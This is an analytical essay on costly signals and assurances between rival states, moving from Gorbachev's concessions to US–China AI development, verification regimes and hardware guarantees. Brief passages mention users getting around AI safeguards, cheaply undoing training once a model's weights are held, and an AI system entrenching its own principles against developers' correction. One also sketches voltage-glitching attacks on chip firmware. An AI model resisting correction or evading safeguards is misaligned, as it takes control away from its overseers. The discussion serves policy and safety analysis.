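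In his 2005 book, Kydd treats the INF Treaty as the first important costly signal of the period. It was about the right size for a trial. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but it kept thousands of other nuclear weapons that could reach Western Europe, so being cheated would not have left it helpless. However, the treaty also removed American missiles in West Germany that could have hit Soviet targets within minutes, and a greedy Soviet Union might have welcomed that trade. Gorbachev's troop cuts are better evidence of peaceful intent, because he asked for nothing in return and because an army planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted the tank divisions he gave up more than almost anything else.

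Ronald Reagan changed his mind about the Soviet Union. At his first press conference as president, he said that Soviet leaders reserved the right to lie and cheat. In May 1988, in Red Square, he said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to "another time, another era". George Shultz, his secretary of state, had changed his mind earlier.

Other Americans took longer to change their minds, or never did. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had been unmoved by Gorbachev's concessions, and he left office a few weeks before the signing of the INF Treaty, so his judgement of the Soviets while in office did not take account of the most costly signals. A senior CIA analyst of Soviet affairs later said that until the autumn of 1988, people who wanted to play down the changes could still argue that the Soviet Union would return to its old ways. After the end of that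 year, he thought, nobody could seriously deny that Gorbachev had made some major breaks with the past.

In January 1989 George H. W. Bush ordered a review of policy towards Moscow, and progress slowed. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, suspected that Gorbachev was using a peace campaign to divide the Western alliance. He also worried that Moscow wanted a rest from the competition so that it could come back stronger. His objection was reasonable in terms of the theory, because the Soviet economy was failing and a greedy state that could no longer afford its army would have cut it too. The cuts were therefore less costly to a greedy Soviet Union than they looked. In April Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, predicted that Gorbachev would fail and that somebody more hostile would replace him. No signal from Gorbachev could settle this familiar worry about successors.

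By the autumn of 1989 Bush was saying that the world would be better off if Gorbachev's reforms succeeded. The observers who held out longest eventually changed their views, which supports Kydd's theory, but only after about two years of increasingly large concessions. A less desperate government might have given up much sooner.

### Reform at home as a signal

The INF Treaty may not have begun the process of building trust between the United States and the Soviet Union. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) argue in *Trust or verification?* that accepting the treaty's inspections was itself an act of trust, because a government that lets its opponent in makes itself vulnerable. On this view, Gorbachev could agree to the inspections only because he had already come to see the United States as more trustworthy. This leaves open what had built that trust, and what had built Reagan's trust in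 him.

Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue that a state's domestic policy can often reveal its intentions abroad without exposing it to exploitation, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. The benefit a state gets from disarming depends heavily on whether its rival disarms too, but a state that frees its dissidents or loosens its economic planning gets most of the benefit of those reforms whatever its rival does.

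A security seeker that is certain its rival will exploit it can still gain from a domestic reform, though not from an arms cut. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1, being cheated is worth -0.9, and a security seeker loses 0.1 if it refuses a step it would have liked to take. Let β be the share of the payoff that doesn't depend on the rival. The security seeker then expects β - 0.9(1 - β) from going ahead and -0.1β from refusing. For an arms cut with β = 0, that is -0.9 against 0, so it refuses. For a domestic reform with β = 0.6, it is 0.24 against -0.06, so it goes ahead. The two options are equal at β = 0.45. Above that, even a large step is worth taking for its own sake, so security seekers don't need to find one of exactly the right size. Rivals with almost no trust in each other could therefore begin with sweeping reforms at home, and move on to arms control once these had created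 some trust.

The Soviet case fits this account fairly well. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, and Shultz wrote that the release impressed some of Gorbachev's severest critics. The number of Soviet Jews allowed to emigrate rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to many times that by 1988. According to Matlock, Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, the Soviet foreign minister's efforts to change the system on human rights did more than anything else to persuade Shultz that he could work with him. In May 1988 Matlock read the Communist Party's proposals for political reform and told Reagan that the Soviet Union would never be the same. The CIA analyst, too, dated the turning point to the months after a party conference that dealt mostly with domestic affairs, although Gorbachev promised at the United Nations to cut his forces in the same period. Reagan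 had also met Gorbachev several times by then, so nobody can say how much of his change of heart was due to the reforms.

A domestic reform is informative only if greedy governments tend to dislike it, and that link is weaker than the one between tanks and invasions. Nineteenth-century Britain, for example, had a free press while its empire was growing. Gorbachev also hoped that his reforms would revive the Soviet economy, which would have made a hostile Soviet Union more dangerous. An American who feared that the Soviets were seeking a breathing space could therefore see the reforms as part of that plan.

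The reform does not have to be liberal, either. When Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a long-term communist agent, because he had once had communist ties. Washington held back its support at first. Park cracked down on communists and pushed through authoritarian economic reforms, which he wanted for his own reasons, and by October the American ambassador reported that the new regime offered much hope. Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year. A Soviet diplomat would presumably have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same arrests.

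## Why signals weaken when winning would be decisive

Gorbachev's concessions left the Soviet Union weaker, so an American government that misjudged him would still have had time to rearm. A country that expects AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage has to ask more of its rival, which must hold back while the country grows so strong that nobody could undo the mistake of trusting it. Patell and Guest adapted older signalling models to find out which assurances still work then. In their game, the builder is the United States, and they start from the hardest case, in which everybody knows that it will get the advantage.

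### A game in three stages

Chance determines whether the builder is a security seeker or a greedy state (Patell and Guest say "restrained" and "aggressive"). The builder knows which it is, but the rival knows only the probability, π, that the builder is a security seeker. The builder then chooses a signal of size m, which may be zero. In the second stage, the rival sees the signal and either launches a preventive war, which ends the game, or waits. If it waits, the builder gets its advantage in the third stage and decides whether to use it to threaten the rival's survival as a state.

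Peace without exploitation gives both sides a payoff of zero, and war gives each side −c. Exploitation gives the rival −V_B, where V_B is larger than c, so a rival certain of exploitation would fight first. A greedy builder gains V_D by exploiting its advantage, while a security seeker gains nothing. How the signal changes these payoffs depends on which of Quek's four kinds of cost it involves. The table gives the payoffs of a greedy builder that has sent the signal. A security seeker's payoffs are the same with V_D set to zero.

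| Kind of cost | Rival attacks | Rival waits, builder exploits | Rival waits, builder holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | -c - m | V_D - m | -m |
| Installment | -c | V_D - m | -m |
| Tying hands | -c | V_D - m | 0 |
| Reducible | -c - m | V_D - m | 0 |

### Costs that a greedy state would gladly pay

Suppose war would reduce each side's payoff by c = 4, and exploiting the rival would bring a greedy builder V_D = 10. The rival will wait if the builder accepts a sunk cost of m and will attack if it doesn't. A security seeker would accept an m of up to c, or 4, since a larger loss would be worse than the war. A greedy state would accept up to V_D + c, or 14, because it avoids the war and also gains V_D. The greedy state's limit is always higher, so it will copy any signal that a security seeker would be willing to send.

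In the earlier examples, costly signals worked because a greedy state either valued trust less than a security seeker did or lost more by signalling. Here a greedy state values trust far more than a security seeker does, so costly signals fail. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the builder bears them whether or not it exploits its advantage. Neither kind of signal changes the rival's beliefs, so the rival waits only if the chance of greed, 1 - π, is at most c/V_B, just as it would have without the signal.

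Sunk costs work better as signals for threats than for assurances. A state that bluffs about its willingness to fight still faces a dangerous war if its opponent calls the bluff. Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive advantage could fight at almost no risk, so a greedy builder loses very little by pretending to be harmless until it has that advantage.

In the model, a signal of a given size costs a security seeker and a greedy state the same. Relaxing that assumption, which goes beyond the model, shows how much the prize matters. To separate the two types with a sunk cost, a builder needs a signal that costs a security seeker no more than 4 and a greedy state at least 14. That may be possible, though difficult, because pulling tanks back from a border costs an invader more than it costs anyone else. If the prize were worth 100 instead of 10, the signal would have to cost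 a greedy state at least 104, or 26 times the most it could cost a security seeker.

### Penalties that hold both types back

With tied hands or reducible costs, the builder loses m if it exploits its advantage and nothing if it keeps its promise in peacetime. If the penalty is 12 and the prize is 10, a greedy builder gets -2 by exploiting and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. Both types make and keep the promise, and the rival waits. Patell and Guest show that this outcome is possible only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploitation (V_D ≤ m).

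The promise has changed what a greedy state will do, so the rival no longer needs to know which type it is facing. The rival still can't tell from the promise what the state wants.

This outcome also depends on the threat of war. A greedy builder accepts the penalty only because it expects the rival to attack a builder that makes no promise. If the rival would wait anyway, the greedy builder would do better to promise nothing and take the 10.

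A promise can also separate the types, but only under odd conditions. Patell and Guest suppose that a greedy builder expects to lose r if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival would then develop powerful AI too. The types separate only if r is at least c and the penalty is at least V_D + c. Say r is 5 and the penalty is 15. A greedy builder that made the promise would lose 5 whether it kept or broke its word, but it would lose only 4 in a war. It therefore refuses to promise, and the rival learns that it is greedy. A security seeker promises and is safe, unless it also fears leaving the advantage unused, in which case it would refuse too.

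Separation is a bad result in this game because the rival attacks as soon as it identifies a greedy builder. If the builder is greedy with probability 0.4, the chance of war is also 0.4. When both types accept a sufficient penalty, there is no war.

### Why the penalty may not last

A penalty that would hurt the United States today might not hurt it after it had won. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose a country with a $30 trillion economy puts up $1 trillion, a thirtieth of its annual output, as a guarantee of good behaviour. If powerful AI made the economy ten times as large, the guarantee would be worth only a three-hundredth of annual output, at the time when the temptation to break the commitment was greatest.

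Concern for reputation also does less to make a promise credible when winning would be decisive. Other countries can punish a state for breaking its word because they expect to deal with it again, but a state that dominated them might no longer care how they treated it. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still have a downside, because ruling the world as a tyrant might be less attractive than leading it by prosperity and example. They don't think this is enough to make a promise credible by itself.

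The other difficulty is the familiar one that intentions can change, which they call the type shift problem. A decisive prize makes it worse, because the people in office may find domination more appealing once it is within reach. No official has ever held such power, so past conduct is a poor guide. Let p be the probability that a security seeker turns greedy before the third stage. By the same rule as in the earlier worked example, the rival waits only if

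p ≤ c/V_B

If exploitation would be ten times as bad for the rival as a preventive war, the rival will accept at most a 10 per cent chance that the builder turns greedy. Suppose it puts that chance at 5 per cent a year. The cumulative risk is just under 10 per cent after two years and 14 per cent after three, so the rival would wait if it expected the advantage to arrive in two years but not if it expected it in three. With the same annual risk, a rival that expected exploitation to be only 1.25 times as bad as war could wait for more than thirty years.

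Patell and Guest present this as a way for the tied-hands outcome to break down. But the penalty in that outcome is large enough to restrain a greedy state, so it would also restrain a security seeker that had turned greedy. The condition matters more when the rival trusts the builder because an earlier signal revealed its character. It also matters if later leaders might want domination more than the negotiators allowed for when they set the penalty.

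### When the two sides disagree about the prize

In the game, both sides know V_D. Letting them disagree about it changes what a promise is worth. This extension does not come from Patell and Guest.

The rival must choose before the builder does, so it compares the penalty with its own guess of what the builder would gain by breaking its assurance. A penalty of 20 reassures a rival that estimates the gain at 10, but not one that estimates it at 100, because that rival expects a greedy builder to accept the penalty and still come out 80 ahead. A builder that privately expects to gain only 10 may think its offer is generous and take offense when the rival treats it as a token gesture.

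The rival will usually be unsure whether the builder is greedy. Suppose it puts the chance at 0.4 and will wait as long as the chance of exploitation is at most 0.10.

| What the rival thinks a greedy builder would gain | Chance of exploitation with no penalty | With a penalty of 20 | With a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Probably 10, but a one-in-five chance of 100 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
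| An even chance of 10 or 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Certainly 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The penalty of 20 prevents a war in the first two rows. It is too small once the rival thinks the chance of the larger gain is above one in four, even though the builder has not changed its plans or its promise.

A builder that publicly claims the winner takes all must therefore offer a stronger guarantee for its promise to be believed. In September 2026, Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He also insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. An official in Beijing who believed him would want a much stronger guarantee than one who thought he was promoting American business.

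A builder's assurances can weaken even if its rival thinks AI will never deliver domination. The rival may still worry that a builder that believes otherwise will try to dominate, and a failed attempt could do a great deal of damage. The rival therefore has to consider what the builder thinks it would gain as well as what it would really gain.

Defensive language also raises the penalty needed to hold a builder to its promise. A government that says losing its lead would be catastrophic is telling its rival that r, the loss it expects from leaving its advantage unused, is large. If r is smaller than c, a greedy builder will keep its promise only if the penalty is at least V_D + r. With a prize of 10 and an r of 3, the penalty must be 13 instead of 10. A security seeker with the same fear would break a promise backed by a penalty of less than 3, even though it doesn't want to dominate anyone.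 Sincere fear makes a builder look less greedy, as in the worked example of the rival's inference, but it also gives the builder a reason to use its lead.

### Raising the penalty

An escrow is an arrangement in which a third party holds assets for people who don't trust each other. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place something valuable in escrow, which it would lose if it attacked. Money works badly because the United States has to get it back eventually, and a greedy government could wait for the last repayment and then attack. Patell and Guest think computer chips are more promising. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country that it had little control over and use them remotely to train and run its systems. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

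But the chips would have to be worth as much as domination, and a Congress that agreed to send a few data centres abroad might not agree to send most of them. The power shift problem also applies, because a country with powerful AI might replace the chips quickly. Patell and Guest mention two ways to limit this. The deposit could grow with the economy, or it could consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant United States might also take its deposit back by force. The host could try to prevent that by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the United States would have to defeat its rival and raid the host at the same moment.

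They also consider automatic degradation, in which a mechanism locks or destroys important American assets if it detects an American first strike. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to military data centres. They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent. If one party reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty doesn't need a brave host government, but somebody has to decide what counts as a first strike. A rival could try to shut down American data centres by forging evidence of one. An override would protect the United States against forgery, but a greedy American government could use it to escape the penalty.

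More conventional measures rely on domestic politics. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, so that a president who ignored it would face a bigger scandal. The requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest note that an AI-enabled first strike might be over sooner and involve no soldiers. Covert action is an even larger gap, because the president can sometimes limit what most of Congress learns about it indefinitely.

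They also propose that the Pentagon give up its power to hide the most secret weapons programmes from most members of Congress when the weapons come from AI. A rival could take this as a sign of restraint, or as a hint that such weapons were on the way. They think the benefit probably outweighs the risk. But in the extension above, a measure that adds a little to the penalty could add much more to the rival's estimate of the prize.

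### Removing the option

A builder might do better to make exploitation impossible than to penalize it. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. If the rival were sure such a guarantee was in place, the size of the prize and the winner of the next election would not matter.

One idea, from the engineer Eric Drexler, is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest see some precedent in the locks that stop a single officer from launching a nuclear missile without authorization, though those locks don't restrain the government that owns the missile. Active shields would have to make up a large share of the American arsenal, since the rival would worry about any weapons that could still fire first. They would also have to be hard to fool. An American government might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and a rival might hide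 a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would also have reason to argue for a trigger it secretly knew how to trick.

A simpler lock would disable a missile if it entered the rival's airspace. Detecting a missile's location is much easier than determining who started a war. But the lock would also make the missile useless for retaliation, so a country that relied on its missiles for deterrence would have trouble accepting it.

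Builders could also limit the AI itself. Developers already publish model specifications, documents that set out how they want their systems to behave. The United States could have developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which it has already pledged in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest think this would have some value as a signal even if American officials could get around it fairly easily. It would be a guarantee only if the systems refused to help violate another country's sovereignty even when the president ordered it.

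Nobody knows how to build a system that refuses so reliably. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of its training. A government that controlled the developer could get the weights. Refusing to design weapons would also not be enough, because a system might still help with ordinary research that later led to new weapons. The United States could also use a law-abiding system to build a successor that was not law-abiding.

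One possible solution to the successor problem is for each system to refuse to help build another that lacks the guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this would be dangerous as well as difficult. Developers want to be able to correct an AI system that turns out to have bad goals, and they couldn't do so if the system permanently protected its own principles. Somebody could also use the same method to lock in malicious principles.

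Research on making AI follow its specification is also a weak signal. Developers and governments want obedient systems for their own reasons, so a greedy state would pay for much of the same research. Even a perfect guarantee that a system follows its specification wouldn't reassure a rival who can't check it, and checking is hard when the owner wants to keep the software secret.

Patell and Guest think several modest measures together might reassure a rival, even though each would be inadequate alone. They do not claim that the United States would or should accept the more drastic measures today.

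### Staying vulnerable

A builder could stay vulnerable to its rival. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, says that vulnerability to punishment for future actions can reassure a rival, but only if the rival believes the punishment would be severe enough to matter. The rival would control the penalty itself and would not have to trust a host country or an American court. Nuclear weapons work this way, mostly because missile defence is so difficult. Mueller suspects they are a special case because a few warheads can do so much harm, although AI may make societies more vulnerable in other ways.

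A rival that could still destroy American cities would not be facing a decisive strategic advantage. If Fearon is right that nuclear retaliation would remain possible after AGI arrives, nuclear-armed states already have much of the protection these promises are meant to provide. If he is wrong, the penalty for breaking the promises disappears in the third stage, when the rival needs it.

The United States could instead keep its AI industry open to attack, so that a rival could stop a bid for domination before it succeeded. This is close to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which great powers would deter each other from such bids by threatening to sabotage them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the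 other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each side would also have to judge from poor intelligence when the other had gone too far, and he fears this would create a hair-trigger balance. Mueller adds that the American AI industry is large, full of spare capacity and mostly privately owned, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure anyone would be physically and politically difficult.

Vulnerable data centres also make a preventive attack easier, which lowers c. The rival then tolerates less risk before attacking, because c/V_B falls. A builder that exposed its data centres to reassure its rival could therefore make an attack more likely.

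Mueller acknowledges that a country cannot maximize both protection and vulnerability, and his later work leans towards protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for a more resilient AI industry and for ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Mazarr's strategy also centres on resilience, with hidden, dispersed and hardened facilities. He would add formal American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI programmes, but calls these only a baseline because the two countries trust each other so little.

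Resilience can prevent a war without reassuring the rival. A rival that thinks its attack would probably fail will tolerate a higher chance that the builder is greedy without attacking, but it may be just as frightened as before. It could then speed up its own programme for safety.

### What uncertainty does for reassurance

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the real world than about their game, because a real rival has doubts about the technology, the American lead and American intentions. Suppose the rival puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 0.6, the chance that the United States would then get one at 0.5, and the chance that it would exploit it at 0.4. The overall chance of exploitation is then 0.12. If the rival would wait at 0.10, American assurances need only lower the last figure from 0.40 to 0.33. Congress might achieve that with a few well-drafted laws.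 If the rival were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the assurances would have to lower the figure from 0.40 to 0.10.

The rival may also expect an American advantage to be temporary, because it hopes to catch up or gain some other kind of strength. A promise then has to hold only until that happens. Holding chips abroad for a fixed period might be enough if the rival used the time to improve its own AI or negotiate a new balance, even though a greedy state could wait for the chips to be returned.

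By this reasoning, boasting makes it harder for a builder to gain its rival's trust. When Trump says that the winner takes all and that the United States is winning, he argues against the first two doubts, so assurances have to rely entirely on the third.

Mazarr expects AI to improve in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country impose its will. He reports that Chinese experts, by most accounts, also see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. If he is right, a game with one enormous temptation at the end is the wrong model. The United States would instead face a series of smaller temptations, and each time it held back would be a costly signal, like the trial round in Kydd's model. A greedy state could still behave well for years while waiting for a larger prize, but it would have to give up each of the smaller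 ones first.

The same uncertainty could disappear quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that either superpower would start a preventive war over AI, including that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the risk would be much higher if it became obvious that one side's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Its rival would then lose the first two doubts within months, while an escrow agreement or a new war powers law could take years to put in place.

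## Telling defensive from offensive AI development

A rival would have less need for escrows and war powers laws if it could tell from the capability itself whether the builder was preparing to attack. This is sometimes possible with weapons. A fortress can't be moved into a neighbour's territory, so a state that builds fortresses instead of tanks gives its neighbours some evidence of its intentions.

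### Jervis's four worlds

In his 1978 article, Jervis described four worlds, defined by the answers to two questions about a period's military technology. The first question is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that a state can destroy its neighbour's army and take its land more easily than it can defend its own. To judge this, he suggested looking at how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its neighbour spends on forces that could attack, and at whether a state that expects war does better by striking first. The second question is distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones.

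| | Observers cannot tell offence from defence | Observers can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Offence has the advantage | Doubly dangerous. Security seekers buy the same weapons as greedy states and may strike first | Security seekers can show what they are, but aggression may still pay |
| Defence has the advantage | A security dilemma remains, but arms that protect one side frighten the other much less | Doubly stable |

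When observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state's choice of weapon works as a costly signal, much like pulling tanks back from a border. Being able to tell them apart still helps when offence has the advantage, because others get some warning when a neighbour starts buying attack weapons.

Leaders can also misjudge whether the technology favours attack or defence. Before 1914 most European general staffs thought that attack had the advantage, and they hurried to mobilise first, but defence proved stronger in the trench warfare that soon followed.

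### Four hard cases

A model that finds software flaws produces the same list whether its owner wants to repair the software or break into it, so a rival learns more from what the owner does with the list. A state that reports a flaw to the software's maker can no longer exploit it once users install the repair, so a greedy state gives up more by reporting than a security seeker does. But the rival sees only the reported flaws. If a state reports 500, the rival can't tell whether it kept another 20 secret.

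Missile defence has been easier to see because it needs radars and interceptors. But Jervis pointed out that nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive", since a shield over one's own cities threatens the other side's deterrent, as the Soviets complained about SDI. AI could also improve a shield without changing how it looks. For example, if a country has 150 interceptors that each stop a warhead half the time, better software might raise that to nine times in ten.

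| Warheads fired at the shield | Get through with the old software | Get through with the new software |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (a full attack) | 1,425 | 1,365 |
| 150 (what survives a first strike) | 75 | 15 |

The improvement hardly matters against a full attack but removes four-fifths of a weakened retaliation. The interceptors would look the same in satellite photographs before and after. Fifteen warheads would still cause a catastrophe, which is one reason Fearon doubts that any shield would make a first strike safe.

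A general model trained for commerce is even harder to classify as defensive or offensive. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that software for planning supply chains can also coordinate swarms of drones, and that a model for discovering drugs could help design a pathogen without any visible sign at the laboratory. They expect militaries to convert some civilian systems within hours instead of months.

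A large data centre is the easiest of the four to find but perhaps the hardest to interpret. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, note that computations leave no such physical trace on a chip. Nuclear inspectors can also schedule visits based on a country's estimated "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nobody can yet estimate how long a data centre would need to produce a dangerous new ability.

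In Jervis's table, AI falls mostly among the cases where observers can't tell offence from defence. Fearon and the advocates of racing disagree about which of the two has the advantage. Jervis thought that secure nuclear retaliation works much like a defensive advantage, so a rival that expects nuclear retaliation to remain secure despite AI would conclude that defence has the advantage. A builder that expects AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage would conclude that offence does, and would see little point in waiting to learn what its rivals intend.

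### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe ask why states have managed to regulate nuclear and chemical technology but not cyber weapons. They compare the main weapon technologies of the last 150 years and conclude that two features matter in combination: how similar the military and civilian versions are, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

Warships and cargo ships look different, so a rival can count warships from a distance. Nuclear reactors for power and for weapons are more alike, so a rival has to go inside to check. But nuclear technology is confined to a small part of a country, and an inspector at a power plant learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is also built into much else, outsiders have to look inside, and doing so would reveal more than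 a state is willing to show. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, and they place AI in it.

They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to distinguish from civilian technology. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it may come to look like an automated cargo ship. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the combatants quickly turned commercial drones into weapons.

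### Making military AI visible

Vaynman and Volpe think governments could slow this down by making military AI look different from civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground, where they could use liquid fuel and carry heavier loads. Neither country did this to reassure anyone, but it made missiles and space rockets easy to tell apart.

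For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and keep records of their reasoning that civilian systems would not need. Members would audit one another and refuse military AI to countries that would not follow the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses nuclear goods. Leading states would gain because visible weapons deter better than hidden ones. Companies would join to sell to governments and to avoid exclusion. Vaynman and Volpe cite the precedent of the American chemical industry, which faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

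A watermark might show Beijing that a system belongs to the Pentagon, but not whether it guides interceptors or plans a first strike. Owners also choose which systems to mark, so a state preparing a surprise could use an unmarked commercial model. Vaynman and Volpe would answer that early commitments to openness make later cheating riskier, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. That answer is weaker for AI, because a hidden AI programme leaves much less for inspectors to find.

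Vaynman and Volpe say that no single country could impose rules because AI development is widespread and lacks choke points. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse disagree, arguing that advanced chips can be traced and counted and that their supply chain is highly concentrated. If they are right, governments might do better to track the chips than to label software defensive or offensive.

Vaynman and Volpe state the most serious limitation themselves. Their cartel can work only if a cheater could not keep a secret lead for long, could not gain much from it, and could not use an early AGI to eliminate its adversaries. A government that expects a decisive strategic advantage rejects these assumptions, so it would have the least reason to trust the scheme even though it would need it most.

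### What inspectors would have to establish

For an assurance to rest on evidence, a rival has to know that the builder's declared systems are what the builder says they are, and that there are no others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this into four checks:

- the builder made its declared models, and their outputs, in the way it claims
- those models have the properties the rules require, such as passing a safety test
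- known data centres are not doing large amounts of undeclared work
- there are no hidden data centres, and no scattered collections of chips that add up to one

A state that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so inspections are only as strong as their weakest check. Suppose the rival starts with a 0.6 belief that the builder is a security seeker, as in the earlier worked example, and that a greedy state would always run a secret project while a security seeker never would. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but find a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, a clean report raises the rival's belief from 0.60 to 0.68. Catching 99 per cent of false declarations would not change this, since the greedy state would still hide its data centre. If inspectors could find a hidden data centre 90 per cent of the time, a clean report would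 raise the belief to 0.94.

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This covers the training of frontier models, but a state could run a flaw-finding model against a rival's power grid on far fewer chips. The threshold will also cover less over time, as chips get faster and developers need fewer of them for the same result. Baker and colleagues expect verification to allow time to prepare defences against new abilities, but not to stop those abilities from spreading indefinitely.

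Someone must also write rules that inspectors can check. An inspector might confirm that a developer used less than an agreed amount of computing to train a model, but that does not show that the model is defensive. Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate unsolved problem.

### What is ready and what would take years

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking, which fall into three groups. The table gives their assessment as of July 2025.

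| Approach | Why it might work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| People: whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | Governments already use all three, and large projects need many people | A small, loyal, closely watched team might keep a secret |
| Devices outside the chips: taps on network traffic, sensors for power use | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Unsolved problems in analysing the data, and perhaps millions of devices to make and install |
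| Security features inside the chips | The clearest view of what each chip does | Poor security records, and owners might have to replace their chips |

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for an early Gemini model, so a government hiding a project like these would have to trust a lot of people. Hiding one will become easier if AI takes over more of the research, though people will still have to build and maintain the data centres.

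The chips are a less reliable basis for telling defensive from offensive development than they sound. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. They calculate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they found, but nobody had yet built or attacked many of the devices involved. Their paper was also an early working draft without formal peer review.

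The best-developed hardware proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, introduced in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency. A small guarantee processor would sit beside each AI chip and check its work against agreed rules, inside a casing that guards against tampering. If the rival only wants to know what a chip has done, the casing need only show whether someone has opened it. If the builder wants to promise what the chip will do, the casing has to disable the chip permanently when anyone interferes. Much like an active shield, this second version removes the builder's option to break the promise instead of penalising a breach.

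Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the processor to all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between 2030 and 2034. Changes to software or firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) would be much faster but easier to defeat. For example, an attacker can sometimes load forged firmware by disrupting a chip's voltage as it checks the signature. Adding processors to chips already in use would fall between these options in speed and security. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent ordinarily, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent if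 national leaders were determined.

Even a good inspection system would catch large violations more reliably than small ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest extensive tests on a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If a cheat slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. But stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device, which inspectors would almost certainly miss.

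### Two different promises

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that a builder might want to prove. A balance of power guarantee is a promise that AI will not put one state far ahead of the others. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the builder may pull ahead but promises not to threaten a rival's survival, especially by undermining its nuclear deterrent. When governments call a programme defensive, most are offering something closer to a sovereignty guarantee.

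A builder could support a balance of power guarantee by limiting the computing it uses for training, sharing its best models, or giving its rivals some ability to switch off its chips. Inspectors can check a training limit fairly easily, but it wouldn't freeze the balance, because a state with more chips overall could still use them to find better algorithms.

The leader would give up much less under a sovereignty guarantee, since it could keep its lead and most of the profits, but inspectors would find the guarantee much harder to check. They could look for familiar threats such as advanced missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union once restricted by treaty. To rule out new ways of finding submarines or disabling command systems, they might have to monitor a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could become less absurd if AI systems on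 monitored chips did most of the research, though it would still be very intrusive. The narrowest guarantee, which protects only nuclear deterrents, would do nothing for countries outside any nuclear umbrella.

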